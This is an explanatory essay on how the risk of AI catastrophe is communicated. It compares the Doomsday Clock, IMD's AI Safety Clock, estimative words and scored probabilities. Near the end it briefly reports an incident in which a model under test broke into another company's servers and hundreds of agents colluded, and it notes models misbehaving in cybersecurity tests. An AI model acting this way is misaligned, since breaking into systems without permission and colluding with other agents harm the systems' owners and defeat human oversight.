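# Communicating the Likelihood of AI Catastrophe: Symbolic Indices, Estimative Words and Calibrated Probabilities

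## Three ways of stating a risk, and how to judge them

People who warn that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a disaster on that scale, have three main ways of saying how likely they think it is. Some use a symbol, most often a clock with its hands near midnight. Some use a word, such as "unlikely" or "low". Others give a number, such as a 10% chance by 2100. Nobody can look up the true likelihood of such an event, so officials, journalists and the public can rely only on these statements. The same belief can sound quite different as a clock time, an adjective or a percentage.

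These formats are older than the worry about AI. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947. ITWeb, a technology news site, lists AI among the reasons for the Clock's 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight, along with nuclear tension, climate change and failing international cooperation. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists developed the practice of grading likelihood in words. The formulas for scoring numerical forecasts come largely from meteorology.

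A *symbolic index* is a single sign or reading that represents a judgment about one or more dangers without stating a probability. On the *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", a highly capable AI system operating outside human control, could do significant harm. IMD (2026) moved the hands forward two minutes in March, to 18 minutes to midnight. The school's researchers consider how well AI systems reason, how far they act without people, how much they can do in the physical world, and how AI is regulated. They give no rule for converting minutes into a probability and say they are not trying to predict.

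An *estimative word* is a word or phrase for likelihood, with or without an official numerical range. For example, the AI company Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), which reports tests of the company's newest model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low".

An *explicit probability* gives the likelihood of a defined event as a number or numerical range. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

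### What a complete statement contains

A full statement of risk has six parts: the event, the forecast period, the conditions, the likelihood, the confidence level and who made the judgment. For example, "This panel thinks that, if AI progress stays rapid, there is a 5% chance of human extinction from AI before 2050, and it considers the evidence for that figure weak." Hardly anyone states a risk this fully, so readers fill in the missing parts themselves.

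*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI disaster, may cover extinction, humanity's permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilization. People quoting the same 10% may therefore mean different disasters. This ambiguity also affects any calculation of expected loss, which is an event's probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this formula and adds that a single extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

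The forecast period is the time within which the event must happen for the forecast to come true. Leaving it out can make agreement look like disagreement. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, in a sentence that gives no date. That is five times Hubinger's 10%. But if the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be about 54%, so the two may hold nearly the same view or very different ones.

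An overall probability also leaves out how the risk depends on conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 30% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and regards the two as equally likely. The overall risk is then 16%. A minister who is sure that progress will be rapid needs the *conditional probability* of 30%, and cannot work it out from the 16% alone.

A confidence level describes how good the evidence behind a judgment is, which is separate from how likely the event is. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, asked report writers at the UN's climate science panel to keep the two apart and warned them not to read confidence as a probability. Anthropic's wording shows how easily the two get mixed up. The company attributes its move from "very low" to "low" to increased uncertainty after incidents in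 which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. That sentence in the system card leaves open whether the likelihood went up or the evidence got worse. Both could have happened, because more uncertainty can raise the estimate itself. Someone who was sure the risk was 0.1%, and now thinks it could equally well be 0.1% or 2%, has a new best estimate of about 1%.

Tang's account suggests that readers care a great deal about whose judgment a risk statement expresses. In early September 2026, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic issued a stark public warning, and Tang thinks it gained traction because people doing safety research inside the labs then also spoke up.

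Set out part by part, the three examples look like this:

| Part | IMD's clock | Anthropic's word | Hubinger's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Uncontrolled AI able to do significant harm | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | AI kills all humans |
| Forecast period | None | None in the sentence | Next decade |
| Conditions | None | None in the sentence | None |
| Likelihood | None (18 minutes) | "Low" | More than 10% |
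| Confidence level | None | Less certain than before | None |
| Whose judgment | The school's researchers | The company | One researcher, reported by Tang |

Symbolic indices usually omit the most information, including the likelihood itself. Estimative words tend to omit a time period or conditions. Numbers tend to omit conditions or a confidence level and sometimes, as with Irving, a date. These omissions are due more to habit than to the formats themselves. A real intelligence forecast quoted in a Policy Options article includes a word, a number, an event and a period in one sentence: it is "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war in the coming six months.

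### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

When statements specify an event, a period and a numerical likelihood, other people can score the forecaster on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. *Discrimination* is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and a forecaster can have either quality without the other.

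Imagine three forecasters who each answer the same 20 questions, and suppose that 5 of the 20 events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Outcomes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% on all 20 | 5 of 20 happen | 0.1875 |
| B | 10% on ten, 40% on ten | 1 of 10 and 4 of 10 happen | 0.165 |
| C | 40% on fifteen, 60% on five | 0 of 15 and 5 of 5 happen | 0.16 |

A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. B is just as well calibrated and separates likelier events from less likely ones, though imperfectly. C separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because events given a 60% chance always happened and events given a 40% chance never did.

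The last column comes from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and what bothered him was that forecasters were playing the marking system, announcing whatever would earn good marks instead of what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the incentive. The reason takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, the score to expect is

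p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Honesty is the best strategy.

Brier's own version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, while the simpler version runs from 0 to 1. On his scale, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained 30% of the time in that set, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters had skill. The method also exposed their overconfidence. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the times they had put the chance at 80% or more.

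B and C have nearly equal scores, but a single average hides how their forecasts differ. *How to measure metacognition* gives a standard way to split the average into the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus resolution, a term that rewards sorting events into groups that turn out differently. In the example, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for everyone. A's calibration error and resolution are both zero. B has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.0225. C has the maximum possible resolution, 0.1875, but a calibration error of 0.16 offsets most of it. C's fault is easier to repair than A's because a reader who knew the record could translate C's 60% into "yes" and 40% into "no", while no similar translation would improve A's forecasts.

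Professionals can make forecasts with good calibration and discrimination. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found high levels of both in more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years of one intelligence unit's work.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Climate scientists use "calibrated language" to mean words with assigned probability ranges. In the guidance from Mastrandrea and colleagues, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "unlikely" means 0–33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. Publishing these definitions is enough to make a vocabulary calibrated in this sense, whereas a forecaster can be called calibrated only on the basis of a record of many forecasts and outcomes.

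A forecaster can easily have either a standard vocabulary or good calibration without the other. A panel could follow the table exactly and still have a dreadful record if half of the events it called "very unlikely" (0–10%) happened. Forecaster B is well calibrated and never used a word from any scale. Giving each word a range does help with checking calibration, but the test is rough and depends on having a long list of events. No more than about a third of those called "unlikely" should happen.

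Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a list of past cases, and nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred. If Hubinger's figure is taken as exactly 10% and an imaginary sceptic's is 0.1%, ten years without catastrophe would give Hubinger a score of 0.01 and the sceptic about 0.000001, where lower is better. The sceptic's better score is only weak evidence, because ten years without catastrophe were 90% likely on one view and 99.9% likely on the other. An observer who initially gave the two views equal weight would end up at about 53 to 47 in the sceptic's favour.

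A good record on other questions may not make up for the lack of one on AI catastrophe. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) doubt that it does even for forecasts of when AI will match people at most valuable work. They point out that no such forecast has yet come due, and that people who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. Extinction is even harder to forecast. A 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) provides some direct evidence. When 38 of its 172 questions had come due, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk. This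 doesn't make their long-run estimates worthless, but it removes the most obvious way of choosing among them.

### Four questions for any format

Even if scores cannot settle which warning is right, researchers can still compare the formats on four points: whether readers understand what the writer meant, whether anyone can check the statement against events, whether the statement changes when the risk does, and what it leads people to do.

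Even specialists can find it hard to tell what probability a word stands for. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were "low", but one party could have meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. Numbers have a milder version of this problem, since, as Mastrandrea and colleagues note, people view a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving.

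A statement of risk can be checked only if it gives at least an event, a period and a likelihood. The clock therefore can't be checked, and neither can "about 50%" until someone attaches a date.

A statement of risk can respond to news without tracking changes in the risk. IMD's clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and has since moved 11 minutes closer, but without a link between minutes and probability, that move could represent a doubling of the risk or a slight increase. Estimative words can be too coarse to show a change. On the climate panel's scale, an estimate could rise from 1% to 30% and still be "unlikely". An explicit probability can show such a change if its author updates it.

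How people use a statement of risk depends on more than its accuracy, so a number can pass the other tests and still be ignored. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock favour numerical forecasting, but in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) they concede that bare probabilities "win few hearts and minds" and that policymakers want to know what to do right now. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

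A format can also have influence while conveying little about the risk, and this is the more serious problem for anyone who judges formats by their impact. IMD takes its clock to the mainstream media to drive public discussion and influence policy. It could fully succeed at this even if readers' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of a hundred, no event could count against the clock's reading, and the hands moved in response to headlines. A law passed because of the clock might be a good one, but its passage would be evidence only that the clock gets attention, not of how likely the catastrophe is.

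## How the Doomsday Clock is set and what its record shows

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock is much older than IMD's AI clock, so anyone can compare its readings with nearly 80 years of history.

### From a magazine cover to a board's judgment

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, needed a cover in 1947 when it turned from a newsletter into a magazine. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock to suggest that little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin's own history, quotes Langsdorf's reason for putting the hands at seven minutes to midnight: "It suited my eye." The Bulletin has made every later change from that starting point, which was chosen for layout and not based on an estimate of danger.

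The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the clock in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He consulted colleagues, changed the setting from seven minutes to midnight to three, and explained his reasons in the magazine. He decided every move until his death in 1973.

Accounts differ on who set the clock after Rabinowitch. Kennette Benedict, who ran the *Bulletin* from 2005 to 2015, named the Science and Security Board in an FAQ that Transcend reposted as *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015). But according to the magazine's own history, the board of directors took over, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' page *Science and Security Board* traces the specialist board to a 2008 vote that split the directors into two bodies. Benedict also dated the split to 2008 in a conversation with the magazine's editor, Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*.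 Most likely, Rabinowitch set the clock for 24 years, the board of directors set it for the next 35, and a board of scientists and policy experts has set it since then.

Today's board meets twice a year. According to Benedict, it tracks the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, atmospheric carbon dioxide, ocean acidity and the rate of sea-level rise. It also considers whether governments and other institutions are keeping their agreements. Members consult colleagues and the *Bulletin*'s Board of Sponsors, which had eight Nobel laureates in 2026. The members who set the clock also help to publicise it by representing the organisation in the media.

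The *Bulletin* has published no formula for setting the Clock. Its then chief executive, Rachel Bronson, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time. The board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in prior years. It gives no weights for the inputs, no threshold for moving the hands and no rule for how far to move them, whereas astronomers' Torino scale for asteroid threats has published thresholds. Benedict compares the board to a doctor who looks at test results, talks to the family and reaches a diagnosis. That is a fair description of the method, but doctors see many patients and find out what happens to them. The board is judging a single case, and the catastrophe it warns of has not happened, so it can't check its judgments against outcomes in the same way.

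Benedict also insists that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that the board studies past events and existing trends. The board itself has been less careful, and some of its statements encourage readers to take the Clock for a forecast. In 2015 and 2016 it announced that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", a claim about the future that uses an estimative word and gives no forecast period. Its 2025 statement, *Closer than ever* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), warned that every second of delay raises the probability of disaster.

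### The settings so far

The *Bulletin* has changed the time 27 times.

| Period | Minutes to midnight (year set) | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1960 | 7 (1947), 3 (1949), 2 (1953), 7 (1960) | Soviet atomic bomb; hydrogen bombs; then superpowers avoiding direct confrontation |
| 1963–1974 | 12 (1963), 7 (1968), 10 (1969), 12 (1972), 9 (1974) | Test ban; regional wars and new nuclear states; two rounds of arms treaties; India's first test |
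| 1980–1991 | 7 (1980), 4 (1981), 3 (1984), 6 (1988), 10 (1990), 17 (1991) | Failed arms talks and renewed Cold War; then missile treaty, fall of the Berlin Wall, deep arms cuts |
| 1995–2012 | 14 (1995), 9 (1998), 7 (2002), 5 (2007), 6 (2010), 5 (2012) | Leftover arsenals; Indian and Pakistani tests; terrorism; North Korea's test; climate change |
| 2015–2026 | 3 (2015), 2.5 (2017), 2 (2018), 100 seconds (2020), 90 seconds (2023), 89 seconds (2025), 85 seconds (2026) | Climate inaction; new weapons programmes; disinformation; war in Ukraine; failures of leadership |

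Nineteen of the changes moved the hands closer to midnight and eight moved them further away, most recently in 2010. The current setting of 85 seconds dates from January 27, 2026, and still appears on the web page for the magazine's latest issue, *November 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of the next announcement.

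Weapons tests and wars usually move the hands toward midnight, and treaties usually move them back. Five of the eight moves away from midnight followed a major arms agreement. Keith Payne, writing in the *National Review* in 2010, thought the *Bulletin* made too much of nuclear testing and formal arms control. Benedict's general answer is that treaties and lines of communication between adversaries are a large part of why catastrophe hasn't happened. The disagreement is about whether treaties cause the danger to fall. If they do, the board is right to reward them, but if governments sign treaties once relations have already improved, the board is recording the improvement late.

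### Does the reading follow the danger?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight both before and after the crisis. On a flight to Washington that year, Harrison Brown, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought the world might end before he landed. Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe* quotes a passage in which Brown said, "Midnight is upon us."

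Benedict explains that the Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis because too little was known at the time about the circumstances or the likely outcome. Afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union installed a direct telephone line and signed the test ban, so the Bulletin moved the hands back to 12 minutes to midnight in 1963. Rabinowitch defended the Clock more generally, saying it was meant to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger and to ignore the ups and downs of international politics.

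This defence is reasonable, but if the hands show the underlying danger, they should have been close to midnight before the crisis. Instead, the *Bulletin* had moved them back from two minutes to seven in 1960, partly because the superpowers were avoiding direct confrontation. Two years later, the superpowers confronted each other directly. One case can't prove that the setting was wrong, since a crisis can break out even when the risk is low, but the setting gave no warning of this one.

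The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related complaint, that the hands were further from midnight in 1962 than in the "far calmer 2007", when they stood at five minutes. The *Bulletin*'s published replies to critics are general and don't name Pinker, but the best of them is that the board judges trends, and that by 2007 it was judging more than nuclear weapons. Still, the board can hardly object when critics compare distant years, because it does so itself. When it chose 100 seconds in 2020, it called the international security situation more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War".

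Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a more recent test. Bronson says the board may move the hands at any time but chose not to after the invasion, because it had already taken the rising tensions into account in 2021. Yet the Clock didn't move in 2021. It stayed at 100 seconds from January 2020 until January 2023, when the board moved it to 90 seconds, largely because of the war. Perhaps the earlier tensions had offset good news elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell because there is no published breakdown.

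Because of secrecy, the board also may not know about some of the most dangerous moments when it chooses a time. In 1984 it moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. A few months earlier, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false, but the public learned of this only years later.

### The meaning of midnight changed

For its first decades the Clock was mainly about nuclear war. In 2007 the *Bulletin* officially widened it to include climate change and new technologies. Benedict told Mecklin that some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* thought this would dilute the message. The board was still arguing about the change when Mecklin joined the staff in 2011.

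They worried about attention, but the change also affected the measurement. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens can't be lower than the chance of any one of them. If the annual risk is 1% from nuclear war and, independently, 0.5% from something else, counting the second danger raises the total to about 1.5% even if the world hasn't changed. The hands moved from seven minutes to five in 2007, after a North Korean nuclear test and amid worries about Iran. Nobody outside the board can say how much of that move came from new dangers and how much from counting old ones for the first time.

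The definition was loose even before then. In 1980 the *Bulletin* justified a two-minute move partly by citing "crises of resources" and growing irrationality in the conduct of states and peoples, which are possible causes of nuclear war rather than nuclear war itself.

Tristin Hopper argued in the *National Post* in 2018 that climate change, though serious, isn't in the same league as total nuclear destruction. Benedict answers that both could destroy civilization and that each makes the other worse. Scarcer water could lead to war, for example, and building more reactors to cut emissions could spread the materials for bombs. Benedict compares asking which threat is greater to debating, in a burning house, whether smoke or a falling timber is the worse way to die. This is a good reason for the magazine to cover both threats but a weaker one for putting them on one dial, because a nuclear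 war could begin on a particular night, while climate damage builds up over decades and has no obvious point for midnight to mark.

### Minutes, seconds and the room that is left

In 2018 the clock stood at two minutes to midnight, so moving it one minute closer would have used up half of the remaining time. In 2020 the board began announcing the time in seconds. Its moves from that year on have been 20 seconds, 10 seconds, 1 second and 4 seconds, or about 17%, 10%, 1% and 4.5% of the time that remained before each move. The move after the first Soviet bomb used up four of the seven remaining minutes, or 57%.

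In the Bulletin's 2025 statement, the board explained that because the world is already so close to the precipice, a move of even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. So a second means more near midnight than far from it, but the board hasn't said how much more.

A setting of 89 seconds is also oddly precise for a panel that says it doesn't calculate. To choose 89 over 90 on the merits, the members would have to detect a change of about 1% in something they have no unit for. More likely, they wanted to signal that things were slightly worse while leaving room for later moves.

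Langsdorf's design showed only the last part of the hour, so when the directors chose 17 minutes in 1991, after a vigorous debate, the setting fell outside the drawing. They could still use it because a clock can run further back, but midnight is a fixed limit. The board can keep moving the hand closer indefinitely by removing a fraction of the remaining time, but the public would have to know to judge each move by the fraction removed.

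### What the statements say about AI

According to Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s three subject areas in 2011 were nuclear weapons, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity later became "disruptive technologies", and Mecklin took the new name as an opening for stories about AI, including the fear that a superintelligent system might kill everyone. The magazine has since begun a year-long AI project with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk.

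The board that sets the Clock has been more reserved. In 2025 it called the idea of AI as an existential threat on its own "highly speculative", though it added that the dangers would grow with each generation of models. It also argued that AI can physically harm people only through a connected device or human decisions. It mostly discussed AI making other dangers worse, citing military targeting in Ukraine and Gaza, the possible use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, the design of biological weapons and the spread of false information.

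The 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among several apocalyptic dangers. The board warned that AI could help someone design pathogens against which people have no effective defence. It criticised the United States, Russia and China for building AI into their armed forces, and the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety. A companion text, *Disruptive technologies* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), adds that relying too heavily on opaque systems in nuclear command could be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision. Both texts drop the words "highly speculative", but neither describes an AI system escaping human control, the event that IMD's clock and many warnings about extinction are concerned with.

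The interviewer Liron Shapira asked the board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, why the clock-setters don't treat rogue AI as the most urgent threat. The board's 2025 wording suggests that it thought the case too speculative. The board's membership may be another reason. A list from Bronson's time as chief executive includes specialists in nuclear policy, climate, public health and cyber policy, but nobody whose main field was AI research.

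The board did not say how much of the four-second move in 2026 was due to AI or any other threat, and blamed a general "failure of leadership". Its members might struggle to work out the shares, because they treat AI largely as something that multiplies other risks. Suppose nuclear war has an annual probability of 1% without AI in command systems and 1.5% with it. Removing the AI would cut the risk by a third and removing the nuclear weapons would eliminate it, so the two "shares" add up to 133%. A board could still report two conditional probabilities, one with AI and one without, but a single clock hand cannot show both.

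Opposite changes can also offset each other in the net movement. If the board had become much more worried about AI and slightly less worried about nuclear war, the result might be the same 85 seconds. The board has not changed the setting since January, so the clock does not reflect the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to change its wording in September.

### Seventy-nine years without midnight

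At the 2015 announcement, a journalist asked why anyone should believe the *Bulletin* this time, when it had been moving the hands for 68 years and the world hadn't ended. The panel replied that forecasting was not its job. Anders Sandberg recounts the exchange in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (2015).

Humanity's long survival could be strong evidence against the Clock's readings or almost none, depending on how much risk each reading represents. The *Bulletin* has never specified this, so any calculation needs an invented rule. One illustrative rule is that the annual risk is inversely proportional to the minutes left, so halving the minutes doubles the risk.

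For each setting, divide the number of years it lasted by its minutes. The seven years at two minutes (1953–1960) contribute 3.5, and the four years at 17 minutes (1991–1995) contribute only 0.24. From 1947 to January 2026 the total is 18.9. If *r* is the annual risk at seven minutes, the chance of no catastrophe over the whole period is

e^(−7*r* × 18.9).

| Annual risk at 7 minutes | Annual risk at 85 seconds | Chance of no catastrophe, 1947–2026 |
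|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 88% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 27% |
| 5% | 25% | 0.1% |

Survival makes the risk in the bottom row very implausible, but it is only weak evidence for choosing between the other two, although they differ tenfold. Someone who initially considered those two equally likely would now give the lower risk a probability of about 77% and the higher one 23%. If midnight means extinction, even that shift may be too large, because people can do this calculation only if extinction hasn't happened.

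Survival also can't show whether the hands moved at the right times. Under the same rule, a clock stuck at 4 minutes 11 seconds since 1947 would imply exactly the same chance of survival as the real settings. Shuffling the real settings wouldn't change that chance either, provided each lasted as long as it did. The journalist's question fairly challenges anyone who reads the Clock as a high annual probability, but it doesn't count against the many lower probabilities that the same readings could represent.

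Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the risk of nuclear war without using the Clock. He assumed an unknown but constant annual probability and updated it on each year without nuclear war, which gave 1.4% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%. Treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely in 1945, and then counting 70 years without nuclear war, reproduces his figures. The average estimate after *n* such years is then 1/(*n* + 2), which for 70 years is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

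The interval runs from about a 0.4% chance of nuclear war over a decade to about 41%. The central figure also depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more initial weight to very low and very high risks and would put it at about 0.7%. Because the method counts only peaceful years, its estimate falls with each year that passes without a war. Under the original assumption, the central figure would be down to 1.2% by 2026, while over the same 11 years the *Bulletin* moved its hands from three minutes to 85 seconds. The board may notice a growing danger, which the formula can't account for, but it has no way to say how much the danger has grown.

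Sandberg wrote that 1.4% "sounds very exact" although it rests on doubtful assumptions, at least one of which is probably wrong. Evidence about near misses and weak points in command systems could improve the estimate, but the risk changes with technology and politics, and warnings may alter it too. He suggested that calling the nuclear risk "unacceptably high" might be better than giving a number. That phrase includes a judgment about values as well as likelihood. The ends of his interval correspond to one nuclear war in about 2,800 years and one in about 20 years, and people could reasonably differ over which of these rates is acceptable.

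Sandberg reads the Clock as a measure of the "strong feeling of urgency" among the people who run it, not of time, probability or distance. This interpretation fits the way the Clock is set better than any other. The Clock can accurately measure the alarm of this small group even if the group is badly wrong about the world. Sandberg thinks it is useful mainly for starting a discussion about what to do.

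### Complaints about method, politics and despair

The journalist James Ball complained in the *New Statesman* that the *Bulletin* has no objective method, and likened it to a doomsday cult without the religion. Alex Barasch criticised it in *Slate* for neither explaining nor trying to quantify how it chooses the time. The *Bulletin* answers this kind of criticism with Benedict's comparison to a doctor, saying that the board uses measurements where it has them and judgment for the rest. The *Bulletin* thus concedes that it has no formula, but expert judgment can be good without one. The well-calibrated intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied also relied on judgment, but they gave probabilities that researchers could check.

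Pinker calls the Clock a political stunt and cites its founder's aim of "scaring men into rationality". Benedict replies that human survival isn't a political agenda, and that the hands have moved as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. Six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans, which also supports Benedict. This defence is harder to make after the 2026 statement, in which the board asks Congress to repudiate President Trump's "war on renewable energy". The board may be right about energy policy, but a reader who disagrees has a reason to discount the time as well, and no separate estimate of the danger to use instead.

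Other critics worry that the Clock discourages people. Sandberg said in 2016 that its "grab bag of threats" could induce paralysis, and that people may do better to work on smaller problems, such as preventing accidental nuclear launches. Barasch thought permanent high alert did not help policy. Benedict told Mecklin that people who make fun of the Clock still pay attention to it, "and that's the main thing". A more practical answer is that the *Bulletin*'s statements also recommend actions. In 2026 the board called for the United States and Russia to resume arms talks, for an international effort to prevent the creation of "mirror life" (synthetic organisms that might escape natural controls), and for the United States, Russia and China to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command. It didn't say how many seconds each step would move the hands back, so governments can't work out where the Clock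 would stand if they took all of them.

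## AI clocks and how people respond to alarm symbols

IMD's AI Safety Clock covers a single danger, so IMD doesn't have to combine nuclear war and climate change in one reading, as the *Bulletin* does. But it still has to turn several judgments into one reading, and like the *Bulletin* it publishes no rule for doing so.

### What midnight stands for

Midnight is the point at which uncontrolled AI *could* do significant harm, so it might pass without anyone getting hurt or even noticing. "Significant harm" also includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. One example in IMD's FAQ is an AI that exploits weak points in financial markets.

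The school has also described midnight in other ways. Soon after the launch, the clock's creator, IMD professor Michael Wade, wrote in TIME that midnight was the tipping point at which uncontrolled AI "could bring about existential risks". A year later, IMD (2025) called it the moment when AI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. A market crash, a loss of control and a threat to human survival would probably come at different times, if they came at all, so a single reading of 18 minutes to midnight can't apply to all three.

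The other end of the dial is vague as well, because IMD hasn't said what state of the world 11 pm represents. IMD (2024) mentioned in its first update that the clock runs only from 11 pm to midnight, which explains why Wade wrote in TIME that the world was "about halfway there" at 29 minutes. On that dial, 18 minutes to midnight is 70% of the way, but a reader who pictures an ordinary 12-hour clock face would get 97.5%, and neither figure is a probability.

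AI clocks do not share a scale either. *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), run by the website INHUMAIN.AI, stood at eight minutes to midnight in February 2026, when IMD's clock stood at 20. The website tracks eight kinds of risk and focuses on irreversible harm. Readers cannot tell from the 12-minute gap which team was more worried.

### Five readings and the people behind them

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave | Minutes moved per month |
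|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models; early AI agents | – |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents; open-source models; military partnerships | About 1 |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap, powerful open models; US deregulation; heavy investment | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 20 | Companies deploying agents widely; AI weapons | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in mainstream products; more military use | 0.3 |

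The hand of IMD's clock has moved more slowly at each update, whether the monthly rate is measured in minutes or as a share of the time that was left. IMD presented the four-minute move of September 2025 as the largest so far and as a sign that risk was escalating faster, but that move covered nearly seven months. Perhaps the danger is growing more slowly, or perhaps the team picks an amount that seems large enough each time it publishes.

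IMD's website still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026, with no sign of an autumn reading. In March, IMD said the next move would depend less on new models than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. One signal to watch was AI systems coordinating with one another. Tang describes a July incident in which a model being tested at OpenAI broke into another AI company's servers and hundreds of agents colluded. That looks a lot like the signal, but IMD published no test for when a threshold has been crossed, so outsiders can't tell whether an update is overdue or the team thinks July's events didn't cross one.

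The team works at IMD's centre for digital and AI transformation, which Wade directs. Wade and a research fellow, Konstantinos Trantopoulos, sign the updates. At the launch, IMD (2024) described a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The team also uses its own research and the opinions of independent experts, whom the FAQ doesn't name. The team acknowledges in its FAQ that few people, if any, are true experts on the risk.

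IMD has not published scores for its three dimensions (sophistication, autonomy and execution), weights for combining them or a rule for converting the result into minutes. Its September 2025 update has a table of the dimensions, but the cells contain phrases rather than numbers. Autonomy, for example, goes from early signs of agents to deployment across whole companies. Wade told TIME's readers that the clock was "based on hard data", and the FAQ describes the clock as more rigorous than the probabilities offered by well-known people, which it calls speculative. That claim is hard to accept. One of the FAQ's examples is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. His estimate is also subjective, but it specifies an event, a period and a condition, so readers know what he is claiming.

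Regulation is supposed to push the clock's hands back. In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade wrote that a governor's veto of a California safety bill had moved the clock closer to midnight and that Europe's AI Act had helped push it back. The published time was 29 minutes to midnight both before and after the veto. IMD has never moved the published hands backwards, even in March 2026, when it reported that the European Union was enforcing its law with fines of up to 7% of a company's global revenue. Readers can't tell from the published time whether enforcement kept the clock further from midnight, or by how much.

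Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* objected that Wade's post depended on money from TONOMUS, a subsidiary of the Saudi city project NEOM, and that fear of all-powerful AI is hype that helps the industry. Nobody has produced evidence that the funding affected the clock's readings, but outsiders couldn't detect such an effect without published scores.

### Three scores and one hand

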